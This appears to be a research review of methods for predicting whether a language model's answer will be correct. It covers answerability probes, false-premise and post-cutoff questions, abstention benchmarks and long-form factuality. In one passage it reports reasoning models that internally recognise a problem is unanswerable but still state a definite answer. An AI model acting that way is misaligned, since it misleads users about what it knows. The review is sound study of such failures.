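Reference answers for obscure facts are also unreliable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* checked 557 of its harder questions drawn from Wikidata and made 119 changes. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked when "Putnam" was founded without specifying which Putnam. About 95% of founding years passed a check against the web, but only 25% of headquarters locations did. Like other grading errors, these could lower a predictor's AUROC on obscure subjects.

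Comparing different questions about the same person would be an even stricter test. The name would be equally familiar in each question, so a predictor could not succeed just by detecting a familiar name. The predictor could still learn that birth years are easier than mothers' names, so researchers would need to compare its scores with the model's usual accuracy on each type of fact. They could start with PopQA subjects that have several questions each, like those Gottesman and Geva used.

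## Unanswerable and false-premise questions

Questions about obscure facts are hard for a model, but they have right answers. Other questions have no right answer, or have one that the model has no way of knowing. Researchers often call both kinds unanswerable.

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing passage | A passage covers architecture up to Early Gothic, and the question is "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" | The passage does not say |
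| False premise | In which year did Charles Dickens publish *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot wrote it |
| Invented entity | How old is the actor Tania Scott? | The name is a random combination of common names |
| Event after training | Who starred in Bong Joon-ho's 2025 film *Mickey 17*? | Robert Pattinson did, but a model trained on earlier text may not know |
| Subjective or unknowable | Do you like to go to the mountains? Are we alone in the universe? | The answer depends on the person, or nobody knows it |

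The Dickens question is made up for illustration. The others come from datasets described below.

### Predicting correctness without a correct answer

A correctness predictor trained on trivia estimates how likely the model's answer is to match the answer key. This estimate still makes sense for the *Mickey 17* question, which has a key that the model will probably fail to match. The Dickens question has no key, so the predictor's ideal score depends on how replies are graded. If the grader marks every reply wrong, the score should be 0. If the grader gives credit for pointing out that George Eliot wrote the novel, the score should be the chance that the model does so. A predictor trained only on questions with true premises has no training examples of either kind of grading.

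If the predictor measures how familiar the names are, the question about Dickens's *Middlemarch* should get a high score, since both the author and the book are famous. If it detects whether the model has recalled a fact, the score could still be high, because the model may well associate *Middlemarch* with 1871. The score should fall only if the hidden states encode the mismatch between author and book and the predictor responds to it.

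Tania Scott is a less useful test because familiarity and recall both predict a low score: the name is unfamiliar, and the model has no age to recall. The score would also be low if the predictor has learned to detect when the model is about to decline, as the trivia-trained probe of Cencerrado and colleagues may have done. Neither familiarity nor recall gives a clear prediction for the question about mountains, where every word is common and there is no fact to recall.

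No published study appears to have trained a correctness predictor on ordinary trivia and reported its scores on questions with false premises or invented names. A simple test would compare the predictor's scores on the Dickens question and the same question about George Eliot. A lower score for Dickens might only mean that the pairing is unusual, so the test would also need questions with true premises that pair famous names in unusual ways, such as what year Dickens met Edgar Allan Poe (1842). If questions with false premises scored lower than these too, familiarity alone could not explain the difference.

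### Detecting that a passage lacks the answer

Researchers have mostly trained detectors directly on unanswerable questions. Such a detector learns what these questions look like in its training data, so its success does not show that a predictor trained on trivia would also detect them.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three language models questions with passages that did or did not contain the answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test; Natural Questions, a set of Google searches; and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts to answer. For the last two, they created unanswerable cases by swapping in a similar paragraph that lacked the answer. They trained a logistic regression to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, using 400 examples of each from each dataset. Its input was the last-layer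 hidden state of the first token the model generated.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column gives the score for labeling every question unanswerable, calculated from the size of each test set.

| Dataset | Model's replies, ordinary prompt | Model's replies, prompt allowing "unanswerable" | Classifier, ordinary prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
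|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered whether or not the passage contained the answer. The classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the hidden states held information that the models were not using in their replies. But on Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable, the classifier did only slightly better than labeling every question unanswerable. On SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, telling the model that it could reply "unanswerable" worked about as well as the classifier.

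The models seem to use some of this information. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of one model's hidden state that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions on SQuAD, the F1 score of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

Classifiers trained on one dataset did worse on the others, though still well above a baseline built from the model's first layer. Beating that baseline shows little, because it scored between 15 and 48 within each dataset, less than always replying "unanswerable" would score.

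Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested the same kind of classifier on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, adding a fourth dataset. They compared it with a difference-of-means direction pointing from answerable to unanswerable questions. To choose the layer and position, they added each candidate direction to the model's hidden state and measured

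average of log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model's next token is "un", the start of "unanswerable". They kept the direction that raised this the most.

Within a dataset, the classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On unseen datasets, the classifier's rate dropped by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a detector can catch more unanswerable questions by flagging more questions overall. On macro-F1, which penalises false alarms, the direction scored 2 to 12 points higher on three of the four datasets, and the classifier scored 8 to 12 points higher on MuSiQue.

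The direction's cut-off also transferred less well than its ranking of questions. With the cut-off reset using labelled questions from the new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% of one derived from that dataset. Lavi and colleagues did not report results for the classifier with a reset cut-off, so some of its apparent failure to transfer may also be due to its cut-off.

The direction may partly measure whether the model is about to abstain. The researchers selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable", which they had instructed the model in the prompt to use when the passage lacked the answer. When they added a large amount of the direction to the hidden state, the model abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones.

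The labels also don't show whether a model knows the answer. One example asks when the NBA added the three-point line, but the passage is about a soccer league. The dataset labels the question unanswerable, although many models could give the year, 1979, from memory. A correctness predictor that gave the question a high score could be marked wrong even though the model knew the answer.

### From missing passages to invented names and false premises

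In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between more varied kinds of unanswerable question. They trained linear probes on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model's hidden states for 2,000 SQuAD questions. They also looked for single sparse-autoencoder features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

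They then applied both to four other datasets:

- 484 reading questions similar to SQuAD's
- 2,000 yes-or-no questions about passages
- 2,000 equations, some of which used a variable with no given value
- 600 questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with a randomly generated name

The linear probe and several features did well on the equations at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20. The top features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The linear probe did badly on the names, though a few features did well. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD questions pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the new datasets varied widely. Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the failures.

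The model's hidden states did contain the relevant information. When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features on each dataset separately, they found some that were more than 80% accurate on every one. The examples in SQuAD were not sufficient to find them. Combinations of several SQuAD-trained features never outperformed the best single feature on the new datasets.

The failure on names is not very surprising given how the task differs from SQuAD. In one example, the writer mentions seeing an article about Gerard Butler and then asks for his age. Another example uses the name Tania Scott. Neither text gives an age, so a probe that had learned to check whether the passage contains the answer should classify both as unanswerable. But the dataset labels the Butler question answerable because the model may know his age from memory. The task therefore requires recognising names. Models'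 hidden states carry good information for this, but training on SQuAD does not reward a probe for using it.

Lavi and colleagues tested their passage-trained directions on CREPE, a set of online forum questions, some of which have false premises. They also tested them on SelfAware, which contains subjective and unknowable questions.

| Test set | F1, original cut-off | F1, cut-off reset on the test domain |
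|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46–57 | 71–79 |
| CREPE (false premises) | 36–46 | 59–62 |

If these are macro-averages, like the paper's main F1 scores, random guessing would score about 50, so transfer to false premises was weak even with the new cut-off. That fits how the tasks differ, since a model can compare a question with a passage without knowing whether the question's assumptions are true. All the directions came from unanswerable examples, so a predictor trained on trivia would have to transfer between tasks that differ even more.

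### Questions about events after training

Questions about recent events usually have a right answer, so an ordinary correctness predictor can be tested on them. But they are easy to recognise. If a test mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, a predictor can succeed by detecting "2025" in the text.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei built a 784-question benchmark, ConfabQA, to separate these effects. Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 62% of the 143 questions about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 33% of the 153 about obscure facts from the same period, and 19.5% of the 488 about later events. The obscure questions matter because the model often gets them wrong even though their answers were probably in its training data.

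Kazei compared each probe with several classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, length, subject and any year it mentioned. The strongest classifier could also use the benchmark's label of each fact as well-known, obscure or recent, except when predicting the cutoff. The table shows accuracy.

| What the classifier predicts | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
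| Whether the event is after the cutoff | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Whether the answer will be correct, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| The same, only questions from before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| The same, only obscure questions | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Whether a failure will be a refusal or a wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| The same, only questions from after the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% |

The text alone gave 95.2% accuracy, so the probe's 98.2% is not strong evidence that the model can detect what lies beyond its training. For correctness, the probe's advantage over the text was at most three points, which is within the variation between test folds. The hidden states were much more useful for predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. This is less surprising, because the prediction is about the model's own behavior and uses hidden states from just before the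 reply.

All 147 of the model's refusals were to questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and many of the refusals began by mentioning that cutoff. The model never refused an obscure older question, even though it got two-thirds of those wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on cues that a question is recent than on whether it knows the answer.

The model also treated some true premises as false when it lacked the relevant knowledge. Asked about *Mickey 17*, it answered that no 2025 film had that title. Asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator*, it answered that he had not directed one. A model trained before a film's release may be unable to tell a real new film from an invented one, so "I don't know" would be a better answer than a guess or a correction.

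Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of ConfabQA, TriviaQA and PopQA, then tested it on the other two. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome by an average of 18.9 points on the same dataset and 15.2 points on a different one. For Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, probes tested on a different dataset did worse than this baseline on average.

Llama's result is good evidence of transfer, but refusals may account for some of it. Llama declined to answer at least 475 of the ConfabQA questions and 63% of those from PopQA, and refusals counted as failures in the probe's labels. When Kazei excluded refusals, Llama's probes kept about 83% of their advantage over the prompt-only classifiers, but that check covered only probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

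The boundary between old and new questions is also imprecise. The answers to 107 of the 488 recent questions predate the stated cutoff, according to the benchmark's own dates. An unverified automated audit of 400 of the recent questions flagged 22 for wrong reference answers or false premises.

### SelfAware and the objection to it

The SelfAware dataset is often used to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. To build it, Yin, Sun and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2023) collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

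In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were subjective, 25 lacked scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 asked people to imagine the future, and 10 were mathematical problems without a single answer. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable questions but not about answerable ones. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 75.5 on 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9.

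Seo and colleagues object that this does not measure self-awareness. The question about liking mountains has the same label for a model with one billion parameters, a model with 70 billion and a person, whatever each knows about mountains. The label depends only on the question, so a reader can solve the task without knowing anything about the model being tested. They call the required skill reading comprehension.

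Yin and colleagues' results support the objection. They assumed that models had the knowledge to answer the answerable questions, since Wikipedia covers them, but GPT-4 got only 43% right. Suppose a perfect correctness predictor gave a score of 1 to the questions GPT-4 answers correctly and 0 to all others. Its AUROC for separating SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones would be only 0.71, because the answerable questions that GPT-4 gets wrong would score 0, the same as the unanswerable ones.

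A classifier could also separate the questions by style rather than answerability, because the dataset's unanswerable questions come from web forums and its answerable ones from research datasets. Matching the questions by meaning reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Why a system still needs to decline

The objection concerns what SelfAware measures, not whether the skill is useful. Someone who asks an assistant for a drug dose without giving the patient's weight needs to be told that the weight is missing, whether the assistant noticed this by examining its own knowledge or by reading the question carefully.

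*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this broader skill with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These included questions with false premises, unknown answers, missing context or unclear intent, as well as subjective questions and questions involving outdated information. An automatic judge counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or otherwise avoided a direct answer. The judge agreed with human annotation 88% of the time.

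Across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often the models abstained on questions they should not answer. Two models trained for reasoning abstained on 24% fewer of these questions, on average, than the models they were built from, even though one of them answered more of the answerable questions correctly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

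Some of the test questions are GSM8K problems with everything deleted except the final question. They would be revealing for a correctness predictor trained on GSM8K, because what remains is short and uses familiar words. A predictor that relied on those features could give the question a high score even though nobody could solve it.

Reasoning models often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem cannot be solved but fail to say so. A detector that reads the hidden states might therefore identify unanswerable questions that the model's replies don't flag. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention with little loss of precision.

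A system could combine an answerability detector with a correctness predictor:

P(good answer) = P(answerable) × P(correct, given that the question is answerable)

For the Dickens question, a predictor trained on trivia might set the last term to 0.9 because the names are familiar. If a detector put the chance that the premise is true at 0.1, the combined score would be 0.09. This works only if the detector has enough relevant information to give a false premise a low probability.

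False alarms limit how much such a detector can help. Suppose it catches 80% of false premises and wrongly flags 10% of valid questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 would be 0.84. But if only 20 of every 1,000 questions that people ask have a false premise, it would flag 16 of those and 98 valid ones, so 86% of its warnings would be wrong. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports this kind of harm. It tests a setup in which a model receives a question's assumptions and retrieved evidence, comments on whether any assumption is false, and suggests how to answer. It finds that weak checking makes answers to questions in general worse.

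## From short answers to long texts

A request such as "Please give me an explanation about Simone Biles" has many good answers, and each contains many claims. The model may get her birthplace right and her medal count wrong, so it is unclear what a single probability that the answer is "correct" would mean. Researchers first have to decide what the predictor should predict.

### One text, several targets

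Suppose a text makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, 19 will be right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or 36%, and for 50 such claims it is 8%. For the 20-claim text, a predictor of the share of correct claims should output 0.95, while a predictor of whether every claim is right should output 0.36. If 19 of the 20 claims are right, the training label is 0.95 for the first predictor and 0 for the second.

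The share of texts without errors can't be calculated from the average accuracy of their claims alone, because errors may cluster in some texts. Suppose every text has 20 claims. If half the texts contain only correct claims, and each claim in the other half has a 90% chance of being correct, average accuracy is 95% and 56% of the texts have no errors.

Another option is to score every claim separately. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and a label of right or wrong. A correctness predictor makes its estimate before the claims exist, so it gives the whole text one score and can't rank the claims within the text.

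Estimating success rates by repeated sampling is also harder for long texts. A grader can compare 30 answers about the capital of Australia with one reference answer, but 30 biographies will make different claims in different words and orders. *DECK* (2026) lists matching claims across samples as an open problem. Averaging the share of correct claims over the 30 texts avoids the matching, but it doesn't show which facts the model can reliably supply.

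### The model chooses what to claim

A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, but it has to supply that date if a trivia question asks for it. Accuracy therefore depends on the instructions as well as the subject. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested this on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. Adding instructions about length and structure cut the share of responses labelled as containing false claims from 83.6% to 12.3% for one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for another. The share barely changed for a base model, which did not follow the instructions. These rates are rough because LongFact has no reference answers, but the drops are very large.

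A model can also get a high share of its claims right by making only a few safe ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, which falls when a text leaves out facts it should contain. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to meet the level of accuracy a user requests, which can mean giving less detail.

A predictor for long texts would have to account for such instructions. The model's hidden states may help. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states encode features of a response before the model writes it, including its length and factual consistency.

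### Errors that lead to more errors

Claims in real texts depend on one another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. When 15% of the items so far in an output were wrong, the models got later items right only about half the time.

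Hard tasks could produce this pattern by causing errors throughout. The researchers therefore edited the models' partial answers to the DNA task, adding or correcting errors, and had the models regenerate a later letter. Each letter's partner follows from a fixed rule, so the edits did not change the right answer for the later letter. Adding errors lowered accuracy, and correcting them raised it by less. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th item.

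Factual writing shows a similar pattern. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a claim was more likely to lack support if the previous claim had lacked it. Measured as a ratio, this effect rose from 1.08 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with eight billion. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti also looked only at texts that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and still found the effect. But these texts can still differ in difficulty, which may account for part of the ratio. *IUQ* (2026) describes one way errors could spread, in which models invent facts to stay consistent with what they have already written.

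Errors also became more common towards the end of a text. On an expanded version of LongFact, the estimated error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 63% to about 72%. Although the bigger model made far fewer errors at both the start and the end, Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rates grow by a larger proportion.

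Later sentences in a long text depend on earlier ones, so a chance mistake in the second sentence could make the rest of the text worse. A predictor that uses only the prompt cannot predict this added variation.

### Labelling claims, and labelling them wrongly

FActScore, a widely used grading method, breaks a biography into short factual statements and checks each against Wikipedia. SAFE also splits the text into claims and looks for outside evidence on each. This takes a lot of computation, since one sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches. Splitting the text can remove context that a claim needs to make sense, and a search can miss evidence.

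Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled names, dates, citations and similar details instead of whole claims. They had Claude 4 Sonnet find these details in a text and check them with web searches. To test this labelling, they inserted mistakes into 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 80.6% of the mistakes but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

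Such errors do far more damage to a label for flawless texts than to an estimate of the share of details that are wrong. If false alarms are independent, a flawless text with 20 details has only a 3% chance (0.842^20) of having none flagged, which would make the label almost useless. The share of details flagged would be about 16% for a flawless text and 29% for a text in which a fifth of the details are wrong. Both shares are too high, but they still rank the two texts correctly.

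### Predicting a flawless explanation

Seo and colleagues tested prediction from the prompt alone on Explain, a dataset they built from the subjects of Mintaka questions. Each prompt asks the model to explain one subject, such as Winston Churchill or the Battle of Gettysburg. A language model then judges the whole text and marks it false if it contains any error, so the task is to predict whether the text will be free of errors. The judge's instructions include no reference text.

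As in their short-answer tests, the researchers compared a probe with a small question-only encoder. To test new topics, they trained on books, films, music and sport, and tested on history, geography, politics and video games.

| Model | Test topics | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | familiar | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3 8B | new | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |
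| Llama 3 70B | familiar | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B | new | 0.577 | 0.666 | 0.089 |

For the smaller model, the probe's AUROC fell by 16 points (out of 100) on new topics, and its advantage over the encoder fell from 15.3 points to 6.7. On short questions from ParaRel, the advantage had grown when the topics changed. Assuming independent, bell-shaped scores reversed the ParaRel result, but here it gives the same answer as subtraction. Under that assumption, model-side information alone would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on familiar topics and 0.65 on new ones. Much of what the probe learned about the model therefore seems specific to the training topics.

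The probability of the first token transferred well on short questions but was no better than guessing on Explain. Seo and colleagues found that the model usually began by repeating the subject's name, which it can do confidently without knowing anything about the subject. Asking for a one-word answer raised the AUROC for the smaller model to 0.62 on new topics, still below the probe's 0.69. A single word may indicate whether the model recognises a subject, but not whether it can write a whole explanation without errors.

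The entity-level predictor KEEN had more success with the share of correct claims as its target, but only on biographies.

No study from 2026 appears to have predicted the accuracy of long texts from the prompt alone. The closest, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026), covers short answers. On average, its best predictions made before the answer were 4.3% worse than its best made afterwards on SQuAD, and 6.6% worse on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev expect the gap to widen as answers get longer and need more reasoning. But HotpotQA answers are also short, so the larger gap there is evidence about combining facts rather than about length.

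*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) used longer answers. It found that hidden states at the end of the prompt can predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies from sample to sample, not whether the answers are correct.

### When the predictor measures length

A predictor of whether a text will be flawless can do well just by estimating how long the text will be. Suppose half of all texts make 10 claims and half make 40, and every claim has the same 95% chance of being right. About 60% of the short texts will be flawless, compared with 13% of the long ones. Ranking the texts from shortest to longest would give an AUROC of 0.75, even though no claim is more reliable than any other.

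Length can be just as informative in practice. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length predicted whether a response contained a false statement (AUROC 0.782), and 97.3% of the longest fifth of responses did. A classifier using length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of query and one other feature raised this only to 0.858.

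Length has a real effect in these examples because an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. But length can also make a confidence score look more accurate than it is, when it affects both the score and the grade the answer receives. One common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a 20-token answer scores 0.36, even if both say the same thing. ROUGE-L also tends to give longer answers lower grades. Santilli and colleagues found that counting tokens or characters was competitive with uncertainty methods when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when language models did the grading.

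A trained probe can pick up this bias from its labels. When Santilli and colleagues trained a probe on ROUGE-L grades, its scores correlated at −0.7 with answer length, but when they trained one on a language model's grades, the correlation was 0. These tests used question-answering datasets and scored answers that the models had already written. A predictor that uses only the prompt could learn the same bias, because hidden states contain information about how long the response will be.

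Length may also have contributed to the Explain results. A probe could have learned which films or athletes lead Llama to write long explanations, and that pattern might not hold for battles or politicians. Seo and colleagues did not report a length baseline. One could test for this by training a second probe to predict only response length and checking how well its output predicts which texts are flawless. Predicting the share of correct claims, instead of whether a text is flawless, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because errors become more common later in a text.

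### Reading the text as it is written

The probes of Obeso and colleagues do a different task from a correctness predictor. They read the hidden state at every token as the model writes, so they can respond to a particular name or date. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens. Taking the highest score suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong.

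On LongFact, a linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B distinguished supported from unsupported details with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.714 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.905.

Linear probes transferred better from long texts to short answers than in the other direction. Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained some probes only on LongFact texts and others only on TriviaQA answers. On trivia, the probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. On long texts, the probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long texts, however many training examples they had. Labelling long texts costs much more than labelling trivia, so avoiding this gap would make a detector for long texts more expensive to build.

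The cause may not be length itself, since LongFact also covers different subjects and has many labelled details per text, compared with one per trivia answer. The experiment also does not show whether a predictor that sees only the prompt would transfer in the same way.

The probes also worked on text from other models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. The researchers conclude that the probes mostly detect signs of factual error that are not specific to the model that wrote the text. In that respect, the probes are more like a knowledgeable reader than a measure of what the writing model can recall.

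The best probes still missed about 30% of the unsupported details in long texts while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. They can also miss errors in how real things are related, such as when a text credits a scientist with a prize that someone else won. In a test on short factual questions, the system stopped the model and gave no answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct ones.

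## Training on more varied data

Training on more trivia data did not improve Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on GSM8K or Obeso and colleagues' probes on long texts. Researchers have therefore tried training on several kinds of question at once. Scores usually rise, but often because the training data include the test tasks. A predictor has become more general only if it also improves on tasks that were not in its training data. Most of these experiments use predictors based on the model's answer or the token probabilities behind it, so they give only indirect evidence about predictors based on the question alone.

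### Adding one unfamiliar dataset

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reported an early test of BERT, a small language model that had been trained on SQuAD to find answers in Wikipedia passages. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in five other reading datasets. Its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets.

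The researchers trained a calibrator, a classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses BERT's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. They trained one version on 3,200 SQuAD questions and another on 1,600 SQuAD questions plus 1,600 from a second dataset. They tested both on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset that neither version had seen, and averaged the results over all 20 pairs of second and third datasets.

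The system could answer 48.2% of questions at 80% accuracy when it used BERT's own confidence to decide which ones to answer. The calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised this to 53.7%, and the one trained on mixed data raised it to 56.1%. A perfect confidence ranking would have allowed 74.9%. Both calibrators had the same number of training examples, so the 2.4-point difference between them came from the variety of the data.

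Training on one dataset improved results on another most when the two were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets as passages, and training on either improved results on the other. Training on any of the datasets did little to improve results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining multiple facts.

Some of the benefit may come from the calibrator recognising which dataset a question comes from. Removing passage length from the mixed calibrator's inputs lowered its coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length is a fair sign of difficulty, because longer passages contain more possible answers, but it also differs greatly between datasets. Kamath and colleagues also varied the share of SQuAD questions in the training and test data. With only SQuAD questions, or none, the calibrator was hardly better than BERT's own confidence. Its main advantage was in giving unfamiliar questions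 lower scores than SQuAD questions, from which we can infer little about whether it could rank the unfamiliar ones among themselves.

### Four tasks and one real test

Kadavath and colleagues trained a second version of P(IK) on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions together. The table compares its AUROC with that of the version trained only on trivia.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks | In the four-task training data? |
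|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | yes |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | yes |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | yes |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | yes |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | no |

LAMBADA and Python were both in the training data, so the large gains on them do not show that P(IK) has become better at unfamiliar tasks. The small rise on TriviaQA does mean that one predictor could cover four tasks without getting worse at the original one.

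Only GSM8K tests generality, and AUROC on it rose by 0.13. But the new training data included arithmetic, which GSM8K problems also require, so the gain may come from that one related task. A version trained only on trivia and arithmetic would help show whether LAMBADA and Python contributed anything.

Calibration on GSM8K remained poor. The trivia-trained predictor's scores had mostly been too low, but the four-task predictor's were too high. A system that used these scores to decide when to trust the model would have rejected too many answers with the first predictor and accepted too many with the second.

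### How mixing can add a shortcut

A predictor trained on a mixture of tasks can reduce its errors by detecting which task a question comes from, because the share of questions the model answers correctly differs between tasks. Training on a single task doesn't allow this, since every question comes from the same task.

Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 30% of obscure trivia right, and the predictor's training data contain equal numbers of each. Predicting 0.6 for every question gives a Brier score of 0.24. Predicting 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.3 for trivia lowers it to 0.15, without any information about which arithmetic or trivia questions the model will get right. Training therefore rewards the predictor for telling the two types of question apart and predicting the average accuracy for each, which is easy to learn because their formats look so different.

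Now suppose the predictor is applied to word problems, of which the model solves 40%. If it fails to distinguish them from arithmetic and assigns them all 0.9, its Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.28 for the original constant of 0.6. Its AUROC on the word problems is 0.5. Something like this could explain the overconfidence on GSM8K, though Kadavath and colleagues did not test for it.

Selecting training questions so that the model succeeds equally often on every task would remove the simplest version of the shortcut. The predictor could still learn how often the model succeeds on each topic within a task, and it would need recalibrating before use on tasks where the model's success rate is much higher or lower than on the training questions.

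### Fine-tuning on 16 datasets

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* trained predictors on a broader mixture of about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. The predictors took both the question and the model's proposed answer as input. One kind was a small neural network on the frozen model's last layer. Another also trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the model's layers that change its hidden states.

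The training mixture contained almost no social science, yet the fine-tuned predictors did about as well on MMLU's social-science questions as on its other subjects. A frozen-model probe trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly to open-ended ones. The fine-tuned predictor, also trained on multiple-choice questions, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on them.

To test how much the predictor relied on topic, the researchers replaced the answers in its training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades. The answers now contained no evidence of whether the model had been right, so the predictor could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as the frozen-model probe, though clearly worse than a version trained on the real answers. Broad training data had therefore not prevented the predictor from learning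 patterns in the questions, and those patterns accounted for much of its success.

### Mathematics and trivia together

A larger detector, Gnosis, uses the model's last-layer hidden states and its attention patterns across the whole question and answer. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained a separate Gnosis detector for each of five models, using answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions.

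In the main results, which cover four of the models, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 on new competition problems and 0.83 to 0.89 on new trivia questions. It was 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU and the only test from outside the training mixture. The average probability of the answer's tokens, a much simpler score that requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 on MMLU-Pro.

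Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that Gnosis learns error patterns that transfer between tasks. The MMLU-Pro results partly support this, since Gnosis beat the average token probability for all four models. But MMLU-Pro includes mathematics questions, so it is not an entirely new domain. The main comparisons are also with other methods rather than with versions of Gnosis trained on mathematics or trivia alone, so they cannot show how much mixing the training data helped.

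### Which signals survive a change of task

Detectors differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one transfers better than another. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied one design choice at a time. They used seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For each dataset, they trained linear probes on 19 kinds of signal recorded while the model wrote its answer.

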